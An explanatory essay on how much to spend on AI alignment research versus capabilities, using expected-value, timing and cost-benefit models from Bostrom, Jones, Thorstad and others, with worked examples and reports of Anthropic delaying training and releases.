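# How much to invest in alignment research before advancing AI capabilities: expected value, timing and the cost of safety

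## What is being decided when alignment is put ahead of capabilities

Companies that build AI systems, philanthropies that fund research and governments that regulate the industry have limited money, computing power and skilled staff. They must decide how to divide these between alignment research, which aims to make AI systems safe, and work that makes the systems more capable. They must also decide whether more capable systems should wait until the safety work has caught up. Philosophers and economists usually treat these choices as decisions under uncertainty. They put values on the possible outcomes of building advanced AI, estimate how safety work changes the odds, and weigh the gain against the resources the work uses and what is lost by waiting.

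Alignment research is meant to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend and avoid serious harm, for example by training a model to report its own mistakes instead of hiding them. Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply, for example by designing a training algorithm that lets a model finish longer programming jobs. Some projects are both, since a model that follows instructions better is also a more useful product. "Safety" covers alignment as well as protecting a model from theft, monitoring what it does in use and blocking people who want to misuse it.

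The remaining terms come from economics. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A venture with a 90 percent chance of earning $100 million and a 10 percent chance of earning nothing has an expected value of $90 million. Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative someone gives up by using a resource, including time, for a particular purpose. If a company moves an engineer from model training to safety monitoring, the opportunity cost is the value of the training work she would otherwise have done. Marginal return is what one more unit of money, labour or time adds, as distinct from the average return so far. For a team of a hundred, it is what a hundred-and-first member would contribute.

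### Share, timing and waiting

"Alignment first" can mean that safety should get a larger share of resources, that safety research should happen early, or that training or release should wait for it. These are separate decisions, and a person can accept one and reject the others. For example, a government could double its grants for alignment research without slowing any company, and a company could hold back a finished model for six months without doing any work on its safety.

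In November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, changed both the share of its resources going to alignment and the schedule for its capabilities work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data) for its next model by at least six weeks. It was also moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, on top of dozens it had already moved. That headcount covers all four kinds of work, so it overstates how many people were added to alignment research.

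Developers decide what share of their own staff and computing power goes to alignment research. Funders decide the share for research outside the companies. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, gets its money mainly from private philanthropies and takes free computing credits but no money from the large AI companies. Governments influence the share through research grants and through laws that require companies to pay for testing.

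When to do safety research is a separate decision from how much to do. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) distinguishes the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he deliberately does not define precisely, from the period after it exists. In his account, safety researchers in the first period can study weaker systems and develop theory, but they do not know the design of the system that will finally matter. Once AGI exists, they can test it directly and perhaps use it as an assistant. A dollar spent today therefore buys a different kind of research from a dollar saved for later. Funders make this choice when they decide whether to spend a budget or hold it back, and developers make it when they decide at what stage of a project to bring in safety staff.

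Finally, waiting can apply to training, use inside the company or release. Anthropic has done some of each. Besides postponing pretraining, it adopted a 14-day period during which a new model may not help to improve future models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days in the same essay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company paused the general release of new frontier models, the most advanced kind, though it had kept updating its existing lines in the preceding months. Developers made all of these decisions voluntarily. Amodei has proposed letting regulators block both commercial release and internal training or deployment where they judge the risk unacceptable, which would give the final decision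 to the government instead of the company.

It matters where in the process the waiting falls. Bostrom writes the launch date as the sum of two periods:

T = T_agi + T_pause

T_agi is the time until AGI is technically ready to deploy, and T_pause is any deliberate delay after that. He thinks T_agi is hard for anyone to change much, because technical difficulty and competitive investment largely determine it. Company leaders or policymakers may have real control over T_pause, and he argues that a small change in T_pause probably makes a larger difference to the outcome. For many settings of his model, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly. Amodei also opposes a halt and sees value in delay, but he wants the delay sooner. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and argues for slowing down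 now, before AI systems can build their successors without human help.

### The basic expression

A single expression can hold all three decisions:

EV(s, t) = [1 − p(s, t)] × V(t) − s − D(t)

Here s is spending on safety and t is the length of the delay. The catastrophe probability p is the chance that launching advanced AI after that delay kills or permanently disempowers humanity. V is the value of success, and D is the direct cost of waiting, such as lost revenue and idle computing power. More research lowers p, and so does more time, up to a point. Delay lowers V, because the benefits arrive later and some people die before then. Each loss from delay belongs in either V or D, but it is easy to count the same loss in both. Part of s is the alignment tax, which LessWrong, a forum where much of this literature appears, defines as the extra cost of an aligned system relative to an unaligned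 one.

Choosing the share sets s, and choosing how long to wait sets t. The timing of the research has no symbol of its own, but it changes how much a given s lowers p, since the same sum can buy more or less safety depending on when researchers spend it.

Treating p as dependent on s and t is a substantive claim. Amodei complains that people used to picture AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, when the risk depends on what builders and governments do. He runs a company whose whole rationale rests on that view, but the logic holds whoever states it. If p were fixed, safety spending and delay would both be pure loss, and the only sensible choices would be to launch at once or never to launch.

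The expression gives a catastrophe the value zero, and it says nothing about the value of never building advanced AI at all, which someone has to estimate separately. Bostrom does this in his simplest model. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and would have about 1,400 years if it succeeded and medicine could hold everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately then raises life expectancy as long as

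(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below about 97 percent. The figure is easy to misread. It marks the point at which average life expectancy stops rising under those assumptions, and a risk can raise life expectancy and still be unacceptable. The calculation takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now, and it values the thousandth extra year of life as highly as the first. Bostrom's later models relax the second assumption. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter objects that readers will remember the paper as a general case for acceleration, although the arithmetic leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. A reply concedes that the person-affecting view may not be the right one all things considered, and defends the exercise as the study of one component of a more complicated ethics.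 That is a fair defence of the model, though it does not stop anyone from quoting 97 percent out of context.

The result also depends on who does the calculation. A developer, a funder and a government can agree on p and still disagree about what to do, because each uses its own V and costs. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that a risk of a few percent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept still more. It also concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because a reckless developer may launch once a technique brings the risk down to a level it will accept.

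### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that success is worth 1,000 units if it comes on the planned date, and that the probability of catastrophe on that date is 10 percent. The developer can launch on schedule with no further safety work. It can spend 5 units on alignment research before the same date, which lowers the probability to 9 percent. Or it can spend the 5 units and also delay the launch by a year, which lowers the probability to 7 percent, costs 5 more units directly, and reduces the value of success by 1 percent. The last row of the table raises the loss in value from a year's delay from 1 percent to 3 percent and leaves the other inputs unchanged.

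| Option | Catastrophe probability | Value of success | Spending plus direct cost of delay | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch on schedule, no extra research | 10% | 1,000 | 0 | 900 |
| Extra research, launch on schedule | 9% | 1,000 | 5 | 905 |
| Extra research, wait a year (1% loss) | 7% | 990 | 10 | 910.7 |
| Extra research, wait a year (3% loss) | 7% | 970 | 10 | 892.1 |

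Waiting is the best option if delay causes a 1 percent loss and the worst if it causes a 3 percent loss. Above a loss of about 1.6 percent, launching on schedule with the extra research is better than waiting. In this example, putting "alignment first" is always right if it means doing more research, but if it means delaying the launch, it is right only when the loss from delay is small.

The year of waiting cuts the probability of failure from 9 to 7 percent, which saves 2 percent of 990, or 19.8 units. It also makes each success worth 10 units less. At the original 91 percent chance of success, that is an expected loss of 9.1 units. Subtracting this loss and the direct cost of 5 units leaves a net gain of 5.7. If the value of success falls by 30 units instead of 10, the expected loss rises to 27.3 units, which is more than the lower risk saves.

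The answer is just as sensitive to how much the research reduces the risk. If the extra year brought the probability down only to 8 percent, the expected value of waiting would be 900.8 even with the smaller loss from delay, and launching on schedule with the research would have the higher expected value. A difference of one percentage point is enough to change the answer, and Bostrom thinks it worth running his models for starting risks anywhere from 1 to 99 percent. A high starting risk reduces the expected loss from waiting, because there is less chance of success to postpone, but it justifies launching later only if the risk is falling in the meantime.

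### The average return and the next unit

Whether to spend more on alignment research depends on what the next unit of spending would return, which past returns don't establish. It is therefore a mistake to argue, as people often do, that the research should get more because it has been excellent value, or less because it has produced little. In the example, each percentage point off the catastrophe probability is worth 10 units. Suppose an earlier 5 units of research had already cut the probability from 14 to 10 percent. That cut was worth 40 units, or 8 for each unit spent. The next 5 units cut it from 10 to 9 percent and return 2 for each unit. A further 5 might cut it only from 9 to 8.8 percent, which returns 0.4 for each unit and loses money.

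After the first 10 units, the alignment research programme has an average return of 5 to 1. Suppose another use of the money, perhaps better security, has returned 1.5 to 1 and would do so again. Alignment research has a much higher average return, but the next unit should go to the other programme because it would return less than 1.5 to 1 if spent on alignment research. In terms of the expression, spending on research should continue until the last unit lowers p by just enough to cover its cost. With V at 1,000, that means a cut of 0.1 percentage points per unit, or 0.15 if the alternative is available, since the opportunity cost of each unit is then 1.5.

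Returns on alignment research need not fall steadily. Bostrom expects researchers to solve the most tractable problems first, which lowers the marginal return over time. But he also expects a burst of rapid progress when AGI-ready systems become available for testing. If so, a programme with a poor record could make rapid progress the next year, and a funder who looked only at its average return so far would cut it just before it became useful.

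### How fast capabilities are moving

All of these calculations need a deadline for the research to succeed. METR estimates the length of programming task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a human. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that this length rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, though the error range for the later estimate is 5 to 66 hours. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by November 2026 METR had found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data released by OpenAI and Google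 that the length of real research tasks AI can handle inside those companies is growing much more slowly than such benchmarks imply.

The evidence is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's own position is partly a forecast. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November which states that Anthropic has met its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it has observed from current models.

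If the faster estimates are right, faster progress directly affects p by leaving less time for alignment research. Suppose researchers expected four years before some dangerous level of capability, and progress towards it then doubles in speed. They now have two years, so to reach the same p they must either do twice as much each year, with more staff or help from the same AI systems, or persuade someone to wait.

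## What delay costs and what a catastrophe costs

The loss from waiting depends on V, the value of success, and on how quickly V shrinks. Both depend mostly on whose lives count. On the impersonal view, which includes people who may exist in the future, the loss from a catastrophe is so much larger than the loss from a delay that a tiny reduction in risk can justify waiting a year. On the person-affecting view, the two losses are close enough that ordinary assumptions about medicine, economic growth and age at death can change whether waiting is worthwhile.

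### Lives lost among the stars

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates the lives lost while humanity lacks the technology to settle other star systems. An advanced civilisation could support people with energy from stars that now goes unused. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. Advanced nanotechnology might extract 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷ per second. Dividing the total for all the stars by the needs of one brain gives 10³⁸ people alive at once. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives. In case computers cannot host people, he also gives an estimate for biological humans of 10 billion around each star, or 10²³ in all.

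A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so these inputs imply that each second of delay loses about 3 × 10²⁸ simulated lives, or 3 × 10¹³ biological ones. Bostrom rounds the larger number up to 10²⁹, which is about three times too high, and later writes "more than" 10²⁹. The error doesn't affect his argument, which depends only on the numbers being huge.

Such losses seem to call for the fastest possible progress. Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion for anyone who wants to maximise total well-being, because galaxies last for billions of years and people can realistically change the arrival of a technology by years or decades. Suppose the future after success lasts L years and is equally valuable throughout. A delay of d years loses at most d/L of its expected value, and a one-point cut in the probability of catastrophe adds 1 percent of what success is worth. The delay is therefore worth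 accepting at least up to the point where

d / L = 0.01

If L is a billion years, d is 10 million years. Bostrom writes "over 10 million", which is right if the future lasts longer than a billion years.

Nobody could apply this exchange rate literally, because other dangers continue during a delay. If they had a 0.1 percent chance of ending civilisation each year, civilisation would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. On the impersonal view, the practical loss from waiting a year is close to the chance of an unrelated disaster in that year, so waiting is worthwhile if it reduces p by more than that. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes that many writers use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from extinction, although he coined it for the loss from delay.

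### A year of delay, counted in present lives

On the person-affecting view, extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of people who already exist. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that extinction would take about 40 years from each of six billion people, assuming none of them would live to benefit from space settlement. He considered that loss comparable to those from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but not the only thing worth doing. But advanced medicine might keep some of those people alive far longer, and he thought it unreasonable to put the chance of that below about 1 percent. People alive now would then have much more to lose from a catastrophe, and also from dying of old age before the medicine arrived, so a person-affecting utilitarian has to care about speed as well as safety.

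A simple example puts the two losses in the same units. About 170,000 people die each day, the figure Bostrom uses in his 2026 paper on timing. Suppose success would end all deaths at once. A year's delay then costs

170,000 × 365 ≈ 62 million lives

while each percentage point of extinction risk costs 82 million expected deaths in a population of 8.2 billion. Dividing 62 million by 8.2 billion gives 0.76 percent, so a year of delay breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points. A six-week delay, the minimum length of Anthropic's postponement, would need a cut of about 0.09 points if it put off the end of death by as long.

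As in the earlier worked example, waiting is easier to justify when the remaining risk is high. The break-even cut in risk is 0.68 percentage points when the remaining risk is 10 percent, and 0.38 points when it is 50 percent.

Counting deaths treats every death as an equal loss. This is reasonable if success would give everyone the same very long life, because an 80-year-old and a child would then lose about the same number of years. It is a mistake if success adds little to anyone's lifespan, because the people who die in an ordinary year are mostly old, while extinction kills people of every age. If an ordinary death takes away 10 years of life and a death by extinction takes away 40, the break-even cut is a quarter as large as when every death counts equally.

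Success may also fall short of ending death. Bostrom assumes the death rate would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which would still mean nearly 6 million deaths a year in today's population. The number of deaths caused by a delay depends heavily on how far the death rate eventually falls, but little on how quickly it falls. If cures took 20 years to reach everyone, a one-year delay would push the whole process back a year and eventually lead to about as many extra deaths as if the cures reached everyone at once.

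Counting future people changes the answer more than any of these corrections. If the future lasts a billion years, a year of delay loses a billionth of it. The table gives the cut in extinction risk that makes up for one year of delay, assuming the remaining risk is low and ignoring the background hazard of extinction.

| What counts, and what success achieves | Break-even cut, in percentage points |
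| --- | --- |
| Present deaths; success ends all of them | 0.76 |
| Present deaths; success leaves the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old | 0.69 |
| Present deaths; success prevents half of them | 0.38 |
| Present life-years; 10 lost per ordinary death, 40 per death by extinction | 0.19 |
| All lives over a billion years of constant value | 0.0000001 |

None of these rows includes the gain from higher living standards, which delay also postpones, or a catastrophe in which people survive but permanently lose power over their future.

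### How much risk growth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighed living standards against extinction. An economist at Stanford, he imagined a planner who can switch on an AI system that raises consumption per person by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent yearly chance of killing everyone. The planner must choose how many years to leave it on. Jones admits that he made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. Once the system is on, the planner should stop when

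v(c) = g / δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is about 6. With growth of 10 percent and a yearly risk of 1 percent, g/δ is 10. The planner switches the system on and keeps it on until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

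How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists describe with a curvature parameter, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. The value of life then rises slowly, and the planner runs the system for 40 years, with consumption growing 55-fold and a total extinction risk of 33 percent. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling. If a year of life today provides 6 units of well-being, infinite consumption would raise that only to 7. The planner stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. When γ is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2 percent.

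The result is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If the risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the ratio of growth to risk falls to 5, which is already below the value of a year of life, so the planner never switches the system on at any of these curvatures. Jones adds that people with different incomes will disagree about the gamble. An extra dollar is worth more to someone in a very poor country, so that person would be more willing to risk death for a much higher standard of living.

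In his richer model, society either adopts AI permanently, with a single immediate risk of extinction, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and life expectancy is 100 years. The next table shows the highest extinction risk the planner would accept. This depends on whether AI brings 10 percent growth or immediate infinite consumption (a "singularity"), and on whether it also doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

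| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth, same lifespan | Infinite consumption, same lifespan | 10% growth, doubled lifespan | Infinite consumption, doubled lifespan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Because well-being has a ceiling, even infinite consumption raises it only from 6 to 7, a gain equal to one seventh of the new total. At the discount rate Jones uses, ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway. The planner should therefore accept a risk of no more than half of one seventh, or 7.1 percent.

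Longer life changes the result because it adds years of well-being instead of pushing each year's well-being closer to its ceiling. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as measured in the same units. At a curvature of 2, a planner would accept a 4.9 percent extinction risk for faster growth alone, but 29 percent if lifespan also doubled.

If lifespans also increase, giving more weight to the future can make the planner accept more risk. Jones lowers the discount rate, net of the birth rate, from 1 percent to −0.45 percent. At a curvature of 2, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lifespans stay the same, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if they double. Much of the rise comes from counting the extra people alive at any time. In a simpler example, the same number of people are born each year and there is no discounting. Doubling their lifespan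 then doubles the population, and a utilitarian would accept a 50 percent risk of extinction in exchange.

Jones and Bostrom analyse different choices, so these figures don't contradict Bostrom's 10 million years. Jones's planner can have long lives only by accepting the risk now, while Bostrom compares reaching the same future sooner with reaching it later and more safely. Jones acknowledges that safety work could lower the risk and make it best to wait, and he modelled spending on such work separately in 2025. The risks he finds acceptable are limits for a society that has nothing more to gain from waiting. He also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse, as he concedes many people do, should set the limits lower.

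Jones's simple model exaggerates the benefit of AI by assuming that the economy doesn't grow at all while the system is off. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds 2 percent growth without AI and spreads the extinction risk over time. With a curvature of 1.01, AI growth of 10 percent and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk the planner accepts falls from about 31 percent to 14 percent. The change is modest for AI that would bring 30 percent growth, because 2 percent is small by comparison.

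Houlden also lets the planner pause for six months before switching on a system that brings 30 percent growth. He assumes that the pause lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most of his cases the pause reduces welfare because it postpones the growth. It helps only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9 percent. In the best case it adds 3.27 percent to the discounted value of the future, while the losses in other cases are around 0.4 percent. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code that makes his original figures for the best length of pause unreliable. The corrected version favours a pause for some of the settings.

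### How long the future would last

Bostrom's exchange rate assumes that a civilisation that survives the arrival of advanced technology will last a very long time. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, examines what happens without this assumption. In his simplest model, every century has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. If the risk is 20 percent per century, the expected value of the future is only four times that of this century. If it is 0.1 percent, the multiple is nearly a thousand.

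Suppose an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk. It raises the chance of survival by f × r, and surviving the century is worth v/r, so the value of the action is

f × r × (v / r) = f × v

If every century starts with the same risk, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of value, whether it falls from 20 percent to 10 or from 2 percent to 1. A cut of one percentage point is worth less when the risk in later centuries is higher. It is worth five years of value if that risk is 20 percent per century, and 500 years if it is 0.2 percent. People who think extinction is likely in every century therefore have less reason to invest in a one-point cut in this one.

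Even if later centuries are more valuable, reducing this century's risk is worth far less when the risk per century is high. If value grows with the square of time, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 50,000 centuries at a risk of 0.2 percent per century, but only 4.5 at 20 percent. When present risk is high, the reduction has enormous value only if the danger will soon pass, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk is 20 percent for two centuries and 0.01 percent afterwards, the same reduction is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, it is worth a tenth of a century, because humanity would probably die out before reaching safety anyway.

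An aligned superintelligence might end the dangerous period. Thorstad mentions this possibility but sets it aside as too large for his paper, which limits how far his conclusion applies to AI. Bostrom argues that such a system could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. If he is right, a successful launch would greatly lengthen the expected future, and a failed one would lose far more than the simple model implies. This is speculation about a technology nobody has built, and Thorstad's concern that later technologies may be even more destructive than today's remains a good reason not to assume permanent safety.

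A stronger reply is that the future risk is uncertain. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a response to Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low probability of surviving for a billion years. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident that the risk is 20 percent per century and 10 percent confident that it is 0.01 percent. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth about ten centuries on average, and almost all of that comes from the 10 percent chance that the risk is low. Ten centuries is far less than Bostrom's 10 million years, but much longer than any delay developers are considering.

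Discounting has a similar effect. At a yearly discount rate of 2 percent, which Houlden notes the White House has endorsed, a year's delay reduces the value of success by about 2 percent. A one-percentage-point cut in risk then justifies only about six months of delay, however large the future is. Bostrom allows that his conclusion would still hold with some discounting, but it would not hold at an ordinary government rate.

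Many utilitarians discount future benefits only to allow for the chance that nobody will be there to enjoy them. The economist Nicholas Stern put that chance at 0.1 percent a year, which would make a one-percentage-point cut in catastrophe risk worth ten years of delay. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Yew-Kwang Ng considers Stern's figure at least ten times too high, and at a tenth of it the cut is worth a century. Giving the two figures equal weight makes the cut worth 55 years. On the person-affecting view, discounting can instead favour waiting, since it reduces the value of the centuries that success might add more than the value of the decades people could lose immediately.

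### Other ways to improve the future

In 2003 Bostrom ranked reducing existential risk as the first, second, third and fourth priority for utilitarians. He meant the risk of extinction or any other outcome that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. He calls a similar rule "maxipok". In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that this exclusive focus makes sense only if nearly all likely futures are either extremely good or close to worthless. In *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, they point out that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become fixed in the coming century, so people could make a surviving future much better or worse without changing the chance of survival.

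Such work raises V in the basic expression instead of lowering p. If p is 10 percent, raising V by 5 percent adds as much expected value as cutting p by 4.5 percentage points. The objection also complicates the case for delay. If a delay cuts p from 10 to 9 percent but lets worse institutions take control, so that V falls by 2 percent, expected value goes down even before counting the direct losses from the delay.

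A commenter on *Against Maxipok* at the Effective Altruism Forum replies that Bostrom called maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, and that a rule of thumb can't be false. That defends the more careful form of the rule, but not the 2003 ranking, which excludes work that improves the future in other ways.

### Tiny probabilities of vast value

With 10³⁸ lives at stake in a single century, a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of saving them is worth 10¹⁸ lives in expectation, more than a hundred million times the present population. Anyone who acted on that calculation would sacrifice everyone alive for an almost negligible chance. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and many take it as a sign that something is wrong with using expected value in such cases.

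Whether the objection to betting on tiny chances applies to AI depends on who is deciding. It doesn't apply to a government that can lower the probability of catastrophe by a full percentage point. It does apply to a donor whose grant lowers that probability by a billionth, if the case for the grant rests on people living millions of years from now. If the donor counts only people alive today, the grant saves about eight lives in expectation, which the donor can compare with the good the same money would do against malaria.

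Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that governments shouldn't base their catastrophe policy on concern for the distant future. In their view, the longtermist case implies that the present generation should accept extreme sacrifices to reduce existential risk, which a democratic government can't adopt as its policy. They also argue that governments don't need the longtermist case, because standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. A 1 percent chance of extinction means 82 million expected deaths among people alive today, about 20 million more than the number of people who now die each year from all causes.

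## How much to spend on reducing the risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses cost-benefit analysis to estimate what share of national income the United States should spend on making extinction less likely, assuming that someone will build advanced AI regardless. Its central assumptions give 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade. Because of a mismatch of units, that figure is far too high for the 1 percent risk Jones assumes, though it would be about right for a 10 percent risk. The result also depends heavily on how much each dollar reduces the risk, which nobody knows.

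### The price of a small risk of death

Governments routinely put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley explain that agencies estimate it by asking people what they would pay or by observing their choices, such as the extra pay they demand for dangerous work. American agencies use about $10 million or slightly more.

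At a value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than America's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. But the $100,000 is a single payment for the rest of someone's life, so it can be spread over many years. It comes to about 12 percent of GDP a year over ten years, or about 6 percent over twenty. These figures are upper limits, because they are what removing the whole risk would be worth.

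Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed 1.3 million Americans. He puts the mortality rate at about 0.3 percent and the loss of output, as people cut back on normal activity, at nearly 4 percent of GDP. The comparison makes large sums seem more reasonable, but it is little help in choosing the right amount. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 0.3 percent risk of death is worth $30,000 per person, or 35 percent of a year's GDP, so Americans gave up far less than the standard value of life implies. Jones accepts that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the best response. The 0.3 percent also counts only the deaths that occurred after people had changed their behaviour, whereas the benefit of the lost output was the deaths it prevented. And people knew much more about how staying at home prevents infection than anyone knows about how a research grant prevents an AI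 catastrophe.

### Jones's model

In the model, one person stands for the whole population and decides what share of income, s, to spend on safety each year for T years. At the end of that period humanity either survives or dies out. In terms of s, the probability of extinction is

δ = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^(sT)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could ever remove, and ξ, the effectiveness of spending, is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones sets δ₀ at 1 percent, φ and ξ at one half, and T at ten years. If the country spends a tenth of its GDP each year for ten years, it spends one year's GDP in total. This cuts the removable risk from 0.5 percent to 0.25 percent and leaves a total risk of 0.75 percent. Spending a second year's GDP halves the removable risk again, which leaves a total of 0.625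 percent. No amount of spending brings the total below 0.5 percent.

The best level of spending satisfies

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the well-being a person loses by giving up the last dollar of consumption. On the right, −δ′(x) is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, and βV is the discounted value of the life that follows if humanity survives. As before, spending should stop once the next dollar brings less benefit than it takes away, but here the loss from each dollar grows as people have less left to consume. Jones values a remaining life at 180 years of average consumption. He reduces this to about 120 because people will be ten years older when the risk arrives and because he discounts the future at 1 percent a year.

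The table gives his published results. Each row after the first changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Extinction risk remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
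| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Halving the risk roughly halves the best share to spend. Making the spending less effective cuts that share by more than half, because the money would do more good as ordinary consumption. Making it more effective also lowers the share, because the country needs less money to remove most of the risk it can remove. In the last row, Jones adds as many future people as are alive now and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of an average American. That triples the value of survival but less than doubles the spending, because there is soon little removable risk left.

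Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the initial risk from between 0 and 2 percent and varying the other inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs but zero in a third, usually because a low risk coincided with ineffective spending. When he let the risk range up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

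### A tenfold undercount of the cost

By a simple check, the baseline spending is more than the risk reduction is worth. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP each year for ten years adds up to 158 percent of a year's GDP, or about $134,000 per person. This lowers each person's risk of dying from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person. Even removing the entire risk would be worth only $100,000 per person by Jones's arithmetic.

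In the March 2025 version of the paper, Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending as a share of income over the whole ten-year period. Because these units don't match, his condition for the optimum compares the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of one year.

Counting the full cost has the same effect as dividing the value of life by ten. The condition depends only on the value of life multiplied by the initial risk, so Jones's baseline results still hold if the risk is ten times as large as the one he states. The best share of GDP to spend is 15.8 percent for a 10 percent risk and 8.3 percent for a 5 percent risk. For a 1 percent risk it is zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Spending becomes worthwhile at an initial risk of about 2.4 percent. If the calculation includes one future generation, the best share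 for a 1 percent risk rises to 2.7 percent.

So the case for very large spending depends on a higher risk than Jones assumed, and many experts estimate one. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. But those estimates are not limited to the next ten years, and Shulman and Thornley note that respondents to an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the questions changed slightly. Someone who puts the risk over the coming decade at 5 percent can accept Jones's conclusion that several percent of GDP would be well spent, but to accept it at 1 percent they would have to care about future generations or expect a better return on the money than Jones does.

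### What a cheaper reduction would justify

Shulman and Thornley expect a far better return. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war, whether or not humanity recovers. They combine these into at least a 17 percent chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Spread evenly over the century, this is 1.85 percent per decade. It gives each American about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

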